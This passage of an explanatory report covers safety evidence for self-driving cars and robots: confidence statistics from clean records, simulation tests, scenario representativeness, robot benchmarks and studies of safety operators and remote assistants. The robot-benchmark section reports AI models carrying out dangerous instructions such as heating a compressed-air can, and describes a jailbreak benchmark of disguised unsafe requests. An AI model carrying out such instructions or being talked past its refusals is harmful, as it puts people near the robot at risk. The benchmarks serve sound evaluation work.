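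*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) presents a calculation that gives the new conditions their own prior. In its example, a car has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. The assessor is 80% confident, for each season separately, that the car fails in no more than one in 10,000 scenarios. The assessor is also 90% confident that the car will do no worse in summer than in winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The assessor wants to support the claim that the car's failure rate in summer is below one in 1,000.

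With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter ones, the worst-case confidence in this claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate that the 1,000 winter scenarios raise confidence as much as about 120 summer ones would. More winter driving would add less and less confidence, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

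The example uses invented figures, and different figures would give a different result. It also moves from harder conditions to easier ones, whereas developers usually start in good weather on familiar streets and then expand to harder conditions. A company moving from summer to winter could hardly claim 90% confidence that winter is no worse. The calculation also assumes the car stays the same, leaving software updates to later work.

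### Failures and incomplete records

After a failure, conservative methods can require much more driving. Suppose a fleet has had one death, and its developer wants 95% confidence that the death rate is below 4.12 per billion miles. A standard calculation with a flat prior, which favours no death rate over another, requires 1.15 billion miles in total. Zhao and colleagues' worst case requires 3.88 billion, even with 90% prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. This is because the assessor allows for the possibility that good cars have only one death in 10¹⁵ miles, in which case a single death is strong evidence that this car isn't one of them.

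For the same reason, it matters whether a company records the type of each failure. A safety monitor can brake when there is no need, or it can let a dangerous manoeuvre through, and a log that only marks "failure" doesn't distinguish between them. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that the missing detail makes no difference until the first failure, after which it can make an enormous difference. In their example, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. An assessor who takes the type of error into account needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. One who ignores it would conclude that about a thousandth of that is enough.

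If the assessor also thinks it possible that a good monitor never makes this type of error, no number of further correct decisions will restore the lost confidence. An assessor with a poor log can get a conservative answer by doing the calculation for every possible combination of error types and keeping the lowest result. The numbers are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad don't convert them into miles or crashes, but the warning applies to any company that hopes cautious statistics will make up for vague records.

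If the assessor doubts that outcomes are independent, a growing clean record raises worst-case confidence at first but eventually lowers it towards zero. This is because a very long clean run starts to suggest persistently easy conditions more than a good monitor. Although this is a worst case, it is another reason to vary the weather, roads and traffic within a stage before counting its miles as evidence.

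### Koopman's objection

Koopman thinks developers shouldn't use a clean record to justify further exposure in this way. In a lecture abstract, *SCSC Talk* (2022), he argued that doing so puts other road users at undue risk. He made the same criticism of phased software releases and of arguments that a system is "probably perfect", which is close to what Pp expresses. His slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), conclude that safety testing without a driver in the car is unsafe, even if the miles build up gradually.

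The 94% example shows why this is a serious objection. At the start, there is a 10% chance that the developer has put a dangerous fault on the road, and after the clean record the chance can still be about 7%. If the fault is there, the developer may learn of it when someone is hurt. The developer chooses how much confidence is enough, but pedestrians and other drivers share the consequences if that choice is wrong.

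Koopman proposes building confidence on the safety case instead of on miles without a mishap. He had already developed a version of this idea with Michael Wagner in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020). The paper starts from the problem that a company has to decide whether to start large-scale driving before it has the evidence that only such driving can provide.

In one example, a developer has simulated 10 billion miles, using data from 100 million miles of real roads, and has tested the car for 10 million miles. If the hazards have a heavy tail, the developer will still have missed many of them. The developer may have good reason to expect the car to be safe, but the margin of error is wide.

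Koopman and Wagner would let the developer deploy on that expectation if it has tested as far as practicable, followed rigorous engineering standards, committed to learning from operation and built a strong safety culture. They call this a positive trust balance. The developer would learn from operation by tracking safety performance indicators. These are measured quantities, and a breach of one shows that a claim in the safety case is false or in doubt. For example, if the case claims that the car always leaves cyclists at least 1.5 metres, the developer would count every closer pass and look for the cause, without waiting for a collision. Koopman and Wagner would not let a developer release a poor system and rely on later updates to fix it.

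Counting near misses can reveal faults sooner and with less harm to the public than waiting for mishaps. It works less well for a rare fault, such as a failure to see one unusual kind of obstacle, because the first sign of it may be a crash. The proposal also leaves open how wide the margin of error may be and how many cars a company may add at each stage. Outsiders would find it hard to judge whether a company's safety culture is strong enough.

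Bishop and colleagues could reply that their method doesn't rely on exposure alone either. Pp has to come from engineering evidence, and a company with little such evidence can expand very little. With a Pp of 7%, the horizon at 95% confidence is only 4% of the distance already covered. Strigini (2021) also responds to people who want engineers to concentrate on good design and stop making up numbers. He agrees that good design is necessary, but points out that some requirements are numerical, such as a limit on extra deaths per year, and someone has to check whether the design is likely to meet them.

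A further reply is that safety cases can be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt on Arguments for* *High Dependability*, give the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples. Suppose a safety case claims that the chance of an accident per trip is at most one in a billion, and assessors are 99% confident that the claim is correct. If it is wrong, they are sure only that the chance is no more than one in 1,000. The most they can claim for the next trip is

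0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

This is 10,000 times the risk stated in the safety case, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the case is wrong. Changing the claim to one in a trillion would make no practical difference. A backup argument that limits how bad the system could be would help at first, though Strigini (2025) notes that it later stops helping. Accident-free operation also reduces the worst case, but slowly. If assessors are 80% confident in a claim of one accident per 100,000 trips, they need about 1,000 accident-free trips before they can put the risk below one in 10,000.

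A company that follows Koopman's advice still has a reason to start with a small fleet, and Koopman and Wagner allow for small pilots. Bishop and colleagues cite the positive trust balance and present their method as a way to quantify that kind of gradual argument. The two sides disagree mainly about how much a clean record should count when a company wants to expand. The formula is more convincing as a reason to limit expansion than as a reason to permit it, because it can show that a planned increase goes beyond the evidence but not that the public should accept a 6% chance of a mishap.

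The limit is only as reliable as the value used for Pp, and engineers have badly misjudged finished systems before. Bishop and colleagues mention early Space Shuttle software that had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy its rocket. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes an experiment to test whether confidence that software is faultless leads to sound predictions. For a self-driving car, much of the evidence for Pp has to come from simulation and closed courses, so the reliability of Pp depends on how well those tests predict the car's behavior on the road.

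## Simulation, test tracks and robot benchmarks

Developers can use two main methods to test a machine before deploying it around the public. They can stage dangerous situations they already know about to check whether the software handles them, or they can let simulated traffic run and see what goes wrong. The second method can also expose dangers nobody listed and, if the simulation is realistic enough, let developers estimate a crash rate.

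### Waymo's library of conflicts

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a staged test that Waymo uses before it removes safety operators. In each scenario another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light, and the car has to brake or swerve. Waymo uses other methods for failures of the car itself, such as a broken sensor.

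Waymo compares its software with a model of a sober driver who is looking at the conflict when it begins. No real driver always meets that standard, because everyone looks away at times. Waymo also runs the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result, which gives the model an advantage over a real driver, who has to choose one.

Researchers test this model driver by rebuilding a real crash in simulation and replacing one of the drivers with the model. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, it replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake, and it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. A car that matched the model would therefore do far better than the people in those crashes. But the sample leaves out every conflict that people handled safely. A new system could do worse in those conflicts, so the 84% doesn't predict how many injuries the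 car would prevent overall.

Waymo's library therefore combines crash records, recordings of ordinary drivers, and conflicts from Waymo's own road tests. Staff act out a conflict at safe distances on a closed track while a car records the scene with its sensors. They use mannequins when a human pedestrian would be at risk. Engineers then change the other vehicles' positions or speeds in simulation until a collision becomes hard to avoid. They build some scenarios, such as high-speed ones, entirely in software.

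Each candidate version of the driving software must go through the library within several weeks, which is possible only because the scoring happens in simulation. Track tests also help check the simulator, since the same software should produce the same outcome in both.

To pass, the software must do at least as well as the model driver at avoiding both collisions and serious injuries in every group of related scenarios, so good results with cars can't offset bad results with cyclists. Waymo also sets a faster response time for the model in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes those groups harder to pass.

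The library concentrates on scenarios in which the model driver sometimes crashes and sometimes doesn't, because only these separate good drivers from mediocre ones. This makes it efficient for comparing versions, but Waymo can't turn the results into a crash rate because it doesn't weight the scenarios by how often they occur.

### Searching for failures in generated traffic

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) simulates traffic in which cars, cyclists and pedestrians react to the car under test and behave as people do in recordings of real traffic. Occasionally, one of them makes a dangerous mistake. For example, a driver may fail to brake when coming within 20 metres of a vehicle moving at least 5 metres per second more slowly. The researchers adjust the probabilities of these mistakes to match real crash statistics.

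If dangerous events were as rare as they are on real roads, the test would take far too long, so TeraSim makes them more common and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose drivers cut in dangerously once every 10,000 miles, and the simulation raises that to once every 100 miles. Counting each resulting crash as a hundredth of a crash then gives the same estimated crash rate with about a hundredth of the driving. Sun and colleagues use a more elaborate version that learns which events to make more frequent, and they report that it reduces the driving needed by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

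The study tested the planner from Autoware Universe, an open-source self-driving program, in about 6,000 episodes that took 936 hours to run. The planner crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, or once every 240 miles. The study's comparison rate for human drivers is 1.86 crashes per million miles, about 2,200 times lower.

The comparison is rough. Sun and colleagues gave the planner the true position of every road user and the true state of every traffic light, so the result excludes perception errors. They also give no margin of error. The human figure is close to the reported-crash rate in the RAND calculation and probably omits minor bumps that a simulator would count. These problems are unlikely to explain a 2,200-fold gap, so the test is good evidence that this planner wasn't ready for public roads. A similar test would be much weaker evidence that a car was 20% safer than human drivers,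 because a small error in the simulated traffic could produce that difference.

In a separate demonstration, TeraSim exposed a failure that would be hard to plan for. Another vehicle cut in, and the car being tested braked to a stop. It then moved off so slowly that the driver behind ran into it. Waymo's collision count would not have included this crash because it excludes rear impacts, and Waymo's test isn't meant to estimate the risk from later conflicts with other road users.

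Still, the designers had programmed both the cut-in and the inattentive driver behind, so TeraSim found a dangerous combination of known hazards rather than a new kind.

### Matching the tests to the road

A simulated crash rate depends on how often each situation appears. As *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) explains, the rate is a weighted sum, with the probability of each scenario as its weight:

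crash rate = sum over all conditions of (share of driving × crash rate in that condition).

Suppose a car has the following rates, and its developer tests it more heavily in difficult conditions.

| Condition | Share of real driving | Share of tests | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 70% | 40% | 1 |
| Dry, night | 20% | 30% | 4 |
| Rain | 10% | 30% | 10 |

With the real shares, the car has 2.5 crashes per million miles, but with the test shares it appears to have 4.6. Extra testing in the rain is useful because it gives a better estimate of the crash rate in rain, but the developer has to use the real shares when adding up the results. If the developer doesn't know those shares, the overall crash rate is uncertain however many tests it runs. For example, if rain makes up 20% of driving and dry days 60%, the true rate is 3.4 crashes per million miles.

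Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, measure the mismatch with the total variation distance:

D = ½ × sum of |share of tests − share of real driving|.

D runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. In the table, D is ½ × (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.3, so the largest difference between the two sets of shares, for any group of conditions, is 30 percentage points. The real shares come from limited observations, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate D under a range of prior beliefs and report an interval. They also count combinations of conditions, because rain, road type and time of day are related.

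Speeds and distances don't fall into natural categories. To compare their distributions in tests and in real driving, *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric* (de Gelder, Hof and colleagues, 2022) uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to shift to become the other. By this measure, a test at 49 km/h matches real driving at 50 km/h almost as well as a test at exactly 50 km/h does.

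The estimated crash rate can be far off even when the test conditions closely match real driving. Suppose the tests include every condition in the right proportion except snow, which they omit. Snow makes up 1% of driving, and the car has 300 crashes per million miles in it. D is only 0.01, but the true crash rate is 5.5 per million miles, more than twice the estimated 2.5. The largest possible error is D multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest crash rates, and a developer can't know the highest rate if it has never tested the condition that causes it. When rare hazards form a heavy tail, the tests may miss many such conditions.

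*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which uses a language model to generate crashes whose types occur in realistic proportions. The real proportions are one of the generator's inputs, so matching them is only partly an independent check of realism. They also come from crashes involving human drivers, and automated cars may crash in other ways.

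### What a few dozen robot trials can show

Robots have no equivalent of police crash records, so much of the evidence about them comes from laboratory trials. These are slow because someone has to reset the objects each time, and 20 trials per task is common. In September 2026, the company Robocurve published RoboHarm, which tested whether AI models would use a pair of robot arms to carry out five dangerous instructions. According to Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused to stab a baby doll in all 20 trials.

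That doesn't establish a refusal rate of 100%. The usual 95% interval extends down to the rate r at which 20 refusals in a row would happen 2.5% of the time:

r²⁰ = 0.025, and therefore r ≈ 0.83.

If a robot succeeds in all 20 trials of a job, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 83% to 100%. It might therefore still fail one time in six, which would mean more than 30 failures a day at 200 jobs a day. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 successes in a row.

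A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot sorted parts in two car factories with 96% success, but doesn't give the number of attempts. The 95% confidence interval would be 80% to 99.9% for 24 successes in 25 attempts, and about 95% to 97% for 2,400 in 2,500.

The interval also assumes that later trials will resemble the earlier ones. Claude refused all 20 doll trials but none of the 80 trials of the other four tasks, which included putting a screwdriver in a toaster. RoboHarm used one wording and one scene for each task. As Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* points out, only the doll task named a violent act, and only the doll task had a human-like target, so it is unclear which of these led to the refusals.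 Another 100 trials with the same wording and doll would narrow the interval but would not settle which one it was.

Small samples also make it hard to tell which of two models is better. Claude put a compressed-air can on a burner in 16 of 20 trials, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 12 of the 19 it didn't refuse. The difference is 17 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −11 to +45. The testers would need about 110 trials per model to reliably detect a real difference of this size.

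Robot safety scores can also be misleading when the robot is clumsy. MolmoAct2, a model from the research institute Ai2, completed 6 of the 71 dangerous tasks it attempted, while Claude completed 34 of 80 and Astra 60 of 97. But MolmoAct2 can't refuse in words, and eight days earlier it had completed none of 100 trials on another Robocurve benchmark. An update that improved its movement could make it more dangerous even if it attempted the same tasks.

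### Combining simulated and real trials

Simulation can supply the extra trials, but the tester has to check it against real ones. One way is to run a small number of trials in both, under matching conditions, and use them to correct a much larger simulated sample:

estimated real success = success rate in all simulated trials + average of (real − simulated) in the matched trials.

Suppose a robot's true success rate is about 70%. With 50 real trials alone, the margin of error is about ±13 percentage points. If the simulator gives the same outcome as reality in 90% of the matched trials, and is too optimistic as often as it is too pessimistic, the margin falls to about ±9 points. Reaching that margin with real trials alone would take 105 trials. If the simulator and reality agree only 60% of the time, the margin is ±18 points, and the tester would do better to ignore the simulation.

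Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's new robot planning model did better than the previous version in all three setups tested: directing a simulated robot, a real robot, and a person who moved the robot by remote control. The third setup helps locate faults. If the planner succeeds when a person moves the robot but fails with the robot's own movement software, the fault probably lies in that software or in how the planner and software work together.

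### ASIMOV and the step from answers to actions

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether AI models recognise physical danger and respond to it. The second version, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), uses realistic images and videos based on reports of real injuries and the operating limits of particular robots. Models have to know, for example, that a box may be too heavy to lift and that a robot shouldn't hand hot coffee to a child. According to *ARC* (2026), the leading models in 2025 all broke the operating limits in at least 30% of cases.

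Later versions of the ASIMOV benchmark test decisions as well as knowledge. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic in July. It measures whether the planning model refuses to send unsafe commands to the model that moves the robot, can predict that a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when uncertain.

The newest version, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out on 10 November 2026. It contains hundreds of instructions that disguise an unsafe request, set in dozens of scenes. Infobae reports Google's figures, which nobody outside the company has verified. Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of the attempts, up from 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. However, someone who wants to misuse a robot can keep trying. If each new wording had an independent 0.5% chance of working, 200 attempts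 would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

A correct answer to a benchmark question is only one step towards safe movement. To avoid handing hot coffee to a child, a robot has to notice the child, recognise that the cup is hot, change its plan in time and stop its arm without spilling the coffee. Benchmark questions often describe the scene, so the model being tested doesn't have to notice the child or recognise that the cup is hot. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites a test in which even models with strong perception refused almost no hazardous instructions.

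Timing is another difficulty. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 is off by 0.96 seconds on average when it has to find the key moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. A robot arm moving at half a metre per second would travel about half a metre in that time. Models also tend to be less accurate when they respond faster. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* found that small models, and models with less computing time, typically did worse.

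Google says that ER 2 stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near and restarts it only when the area is clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this kind of feature as ongoing research and states that it "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Industrial standards set how reliable a safety function must be, and a model's accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show that a robot meets that requirement. A robot working near people therefore still needs a separate protective stop that doesn't depend on the AI model's judgement.

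Tests of whole tasks are more relevant to rollout decisions. Google reports that a new method in Gemini Robotics 2.5, which reviews the robot's reasoning as it acts, increased safe task completion by 43% when people were nearby. Infobae's report on the result doesn't give the starting rate. If the 43% is a relative increase, the rate could have risen from 20% to 29% or from 60% to 86%, which would justify very different amounts of supervision.

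### Simulators that learn from video

Engineers traditionally build a simulator by writing rules for how objects move and what the sensors detect. A learned world model is instead trained on examples from the real world, and it predicts, often as video, what will happen next given the machine's actions. It could make testing much cheaper, especially for robots that handle cloth, food and other things that are hard to describe with rules.

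In early 2025, Sun and colleagues judged that world models for driving produced convincing images but often got people's behavior and vehicle physics wrong. These errors became more common as the simulation went on, so the models were suitable only for short scenarios. Google's newer robots, however, carry out tasks that last several minutes. If, for illustration, each simulated second had a 2% chance of a serious physical error, 85% of eight-second runs would be free of such errors, but only 30% of one-minute runs would be.

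By November 2026, Google was using Gemini 4 Argon to generate thousands of simulations from one real scene and to help investigate why tasks had failed, according to Infobae. This is good evidence that AI-generated simulation now helps with development, but not that the results predict how often a robot will fail in a real kitchen. The simulations may all repeat the same mistake about friction or weight.

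Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* argues that developers should check world models against real data, including data from rare but serious situations. This is hard because the model's training data probably contains few examples of those situations. A world model trained mostly on ordinary driving may predict an ordinary outcome when a crash is more likely. If the driving software was trained on the same data, the test may miss exactly the hazards that the software can't handle.

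A world model that overestimates success rates can still help a developer choose between versions of a robot's software. Suppose three versions succeed in 60%, 70% and 80% of simulated trials but in 35%, 50% and 65% of real ones. The simulation ranks the versions correctly, so the developer could use it to select one for real trials, but not to decide how many people the robot may work among.

### From test results to a prior

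Before road testing begins, the developer needs a value for Pp, the prior probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. Suppose the developer starts at 50%, and its tests would reveal a dangerous fault, if there is one, 80% of the time. If the tests reveal nothing, then

Pp = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83.

After a given distance of safe driving, this supports 95% confidence in slightly more than the same distance of further safe driving. If the tests would reveal a fault only half the time, Pp is 0.67 and the supported distance falls to about 40% of the distance already driven. The value of a clean test depends on how likely the tests are to find an existing fault, and running the same scenarios another million times doesn't increase that likelihood.

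Developers can get some evidence of how much their tests cover by comparing them with what happens on the road. Waymo already checks whether conflicts from its road tests appear in its scenario library, and adds the ones that don't. If 18 of the next 20 conflicts were already there, the library would cover about 90% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 99%. This may overestimate how many faults the tests find, because a scenario in the library can still be too easy or too unrealistic to make the software fail. During the first public stage, the developer relies on the safety operator to catch whatever the tests missed.

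## Experiments on the people who supervise

A safety operator's job gets harder as the car improves. An operator who covers 100 miles a shift takes over about once a day if the car needs help every 100 miles, but about twice a year if it needs help every 10,000 miles.

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, call this the irony of automation: the better the automation, the less attention drivers pay and the less able they are to resume control. It matters for a staged rollout because

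rate of uncorrected errors = rate of dangerous errors × share the operator misses.

Suppose a hypothetical car makes a dangerous error every 100 miles, and an alert operator misses 2% of them, so one error gets through every 5,000 miles. The developer then makes the car ten times better, but the operator relaxes and misses 30%. An error now gets through about every 3,300 miles, so the better car is more dangerous. After another tenfold improvement, an error gets through about every 33,000 miles, which is safer than at the start even with the inattentive operator. The riskiest period may therefore come in the middle of supervised testing, when the car is reliable enough for operators to relax but still makes too many errors for that to be safe.

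### Drivers who watched and still crashed

Victor and colleagues, a team at Volvo Cars, ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The best-known result comes from the 76 drivers in the second and third experiments. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later reviewed the video of those 76 drivers and described the set-up in detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*.

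Each driver spent 30 minutes supervising a Volvo XC90 on a rural test road near Gothenburg while it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The automation was simulated, with a safety driver in the back seat. Then the car in front suddenly left the lane, exposing either a garbage bag or an inflatable car about 60 metres ahead. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers, or 28%, hit the object while looking at it. The 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 39%.

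The drivers knew the system had limits. Sixty had received classroom training and the other 16 had read instructions. The examples of situations they would have to handle included objects in the lane. Reminders kept their eyes on the road. Thirty also had to keep their hands on the wheel, but they crashed about as often as the others and responded no earlier.

According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 95% of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, and 77% said that they hadn't realised they needed to do anything, or had realised too late. Some never touched the wheel. All of them reported high trust in the automation, but they gave that rating after the event, when those who had done nothing had a reason to claim it. The video is better evidence, and it shows that the drivers who crashed were generally later than those who didn't at every step, from the first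 sign of surprise to steering and braking.

A simple calculation shows how little hesitation the drivers could afford. If a car is travelling at speed v and brakes at rate a, it needs v²/2a to stop, so a driver who sees an obstacle at distance d has

time to react = (d − v²/2a) / v.

At 70 km/h, or 19.4 metres per second, a car braking hard at 7 metres per second squared takes 27 metres to stop. That leaves 33 of the 60 metres, or 1.7 seconds, before the driver must brake. A driver who waits one second to see whether the car has noticed the obstacle has 0.7 seconds left. Steering around the obstacle may take less room than stopping, so some drivers who reacted later could still have avoided it.

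The experiment may overstate the problem, because people on a closed track with two staff members in the back seat could reasonably assume that nobody would let them get hurt. But it may also understate the problem, because half an hour is a short time to become complacent.

Watching the road still matters. A further analysis of the same drivers, summarised by Pipkorn and colleagues, found that 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. Slow responses to the attention reminders were another warning sign. A camera that tracks an operator's gaze could therefore identify some people at higher risk, but it can't detect whether someone looking at an obstacle expects the car to brake for it.

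### How long a takeover takes

A larger body of research measures how quickly people take control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies measured the time from a takeover request, or from the appearance of a hazard, to the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean was 2.72 seconds across 520 averages from different experimental conditions.

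The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, mostly because the tasks were so different. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and few people rush when they have a minute. In studies that compared conditions directly, Zhang and colleagues found these average differences:

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time available instead of short | +1.35 s |
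| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s |
| Takeover request given instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |

A safety operator can't count on matching the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without a takeover request, but an operator gets no request when the software fails to detect its own mistake. The averages also exclude participants who never reacted, so they would have left out the Volvo drivers who hit the obstacle without touching the controls. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where a slow response can't injure anyone.

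The slowest responses matter most for safety. Suppose takeover times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds and follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About one takeover in 20 would take longer than five seconds, and about one in 140 longer than seven. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the likelihood of a crash or set a safe warning time.

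A driver can take over quickly from an automated car but still do it badly, by braking or swerving too hard. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describes a simulator experiment that scores both the speed and the quality of each takeover, in nine combinations of traffic density and distracting task.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes another simulator experiment, at Delft University of Technology. Drivers travelling at 100 km/h worked on a memory task until a request to take over came seven seconds before a collision. Each driver did this nine times, and the request came within a minute of the automation starting to drive. By the formula above, the drivers had about five seconds before they needed to brake hard, three times as long as the Volvo drivers. An experiment like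 this measures how a practised driver responds to an alarm, so it can refine the takeover times but cannot confirm or overturn the Volvo result.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* examines a task closer to the supervisor's. Level 2 automation steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. In this simulator study, people supervising such a system made their first manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, than people driving manually. Most manual drivers acted before the hazard had fully developed. This agrees with the Volvo result that supervising delays the response, but the study doesn't show how often the delay would cause a crash.

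### Trained safety operators

Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary drivers. Professional safety operators have several advantages. They know they are in a prototype, they aren't supposed to be reading or using a phone, and they may have taken over many times before. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers responded faster when they had practiced taking over and when they could anticipate a takeover.

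Operators also see the software fail. For *Work with AI and Work for AI*, Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 safety drivers, whose employers recruit experienced drivers. The drivers described how they cope with defective algorithms and adjust their view of the car as they work with it. Someone who saw the car misjudge a cyclist last week probably won't assume it has seen the next one. This distrust may protect better than a classroom warning, which didn't prevent the Volvo crashes.

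But the protection lasts only while the car keeps failing. If months pass without a serious mistake, an operator has the same reason to trust the car as the Volvo drivers had, and has supervised it for much longer than 30 minutes. A software update can make this worse, because the operator learned what the car handles well from the old version. Chu and colleagues also found that safety drivers have to take on risks that build up elsewhere in the industry. Interviews can reveal such pressures, but not how many dangerous errors operators miss.

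A second operator is an obvious precaution, but two people can miss the same errors, especially after watching the same car drive well all morning, and each may expect the other to speak up. If each missed 28% of errors independently of the other, both would miss only about 8%. A second person probably helps more with a different task, such as watching a display of what the software has detected and calling out anything missing from it. This would directly address the Volvo drivers' mistake about whether the car had detected the obstacle.

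Developers could measure how often their operators miss faults by staging faults on a closed course. By the rule of three, if operators caught all 60 staged faults, the developer could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of such faults. The operators would have to be unaware of when a fault was coming, and ideally would have spent several uneventful hours in the car beforehand, because otherwise the test would measure them at their most alert. Having an operator in the car doesn't always prevent a crash. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety operator at the wheel. The tests would be slow and expensive, but a company that relies on its operators to protect the public needs some estimate of how often they fail.

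### Supervising from a distance

More is public about remote staff, because US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about them in February 2026. All seven, including the driverless truck company Aurora (2026), replied with letters describing training, shifts and safeguards. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, adds figures from follow-up questions. Markey then urged federal safety officials to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

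In the table, a dash means that neither the letters nor the senator's report gives a figure.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst-case delay | Length of remote shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | — | — | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | 7 h 45 min |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to staff, 80 ms back | — | — |
| Nuro | 200 ms | — | — |
| Tesla | — | — | about 7.5 hours at the desk |
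| Waymo | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines) | — | about 9 hours |
| Zoox | — | 333 ms | — |

Working conditions vary more than the shift lengths suggest. May Mobility requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's letter mentions lunch and additional breaks but not their length. Motional trains its staff for about 60 days. Waymo retrains its agents every six months and withdraws their certification at once if they make a mistake. Tesla uses software to detect inattention. None of the letters gives evidence of how much these measures reduce errors.

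Delay would be a serious problem if remote staff had to prevent collisions. Suppose the images take half a second to arrive and the command takes another half second to return. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), a car travels about 14 metres during this one-second delay and another 28 during a two-second human reaction. It then needs another 14 metres to brake, for a total of about 56. A perfect connection or a safety operator in the car would eliminate only the 14 metres travelled during the connection delay.

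Two seconds is also optimistic for someone who has just connected. A safety operator has been watching the street and may know that the van ahead has been double-parked for a minute or that a police officer is waving cars through. A remote assistant has to work this out from the car's cameras and other sensors. If that takes ten seconds, a car at 50 km/h covers 139 metres. The assistant also can't lean out to look around a lorry or feel the car brake, and if dirt has blocked a camera, the assistant may miss the same object as the software.

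The companies therefore design their systems so that the car doesn't depend on a quick answer. Waymo states in its letter that requests for remote assistance aren't designed to help avoid collisions in real time, and the car keeps driving, or stops, while it waits. Only Tesla allows its staff to drive a car remotely, as a last resort, from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph. At that speed, the car travels 13 metres during three seconds of delay and reaction time.

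The assistants' advice can be wrong too. All seven companies assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But the senator's report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Software can reject advice that conflicts with its sensor data, such as a path that would hit a cyclist. But cars often request help because the software can't interpret something with confidence, and it is then less able to reject bad advice about it.

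### How many vehicles one person can serve

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one agent for every 43 vehicles, though not every vehicle is on the road at once. None of the other six companies gave the senator a comparable figure. Waymo treats the ratio of agents to vehicles as confidential in its letter, though the letter contains both numbers.

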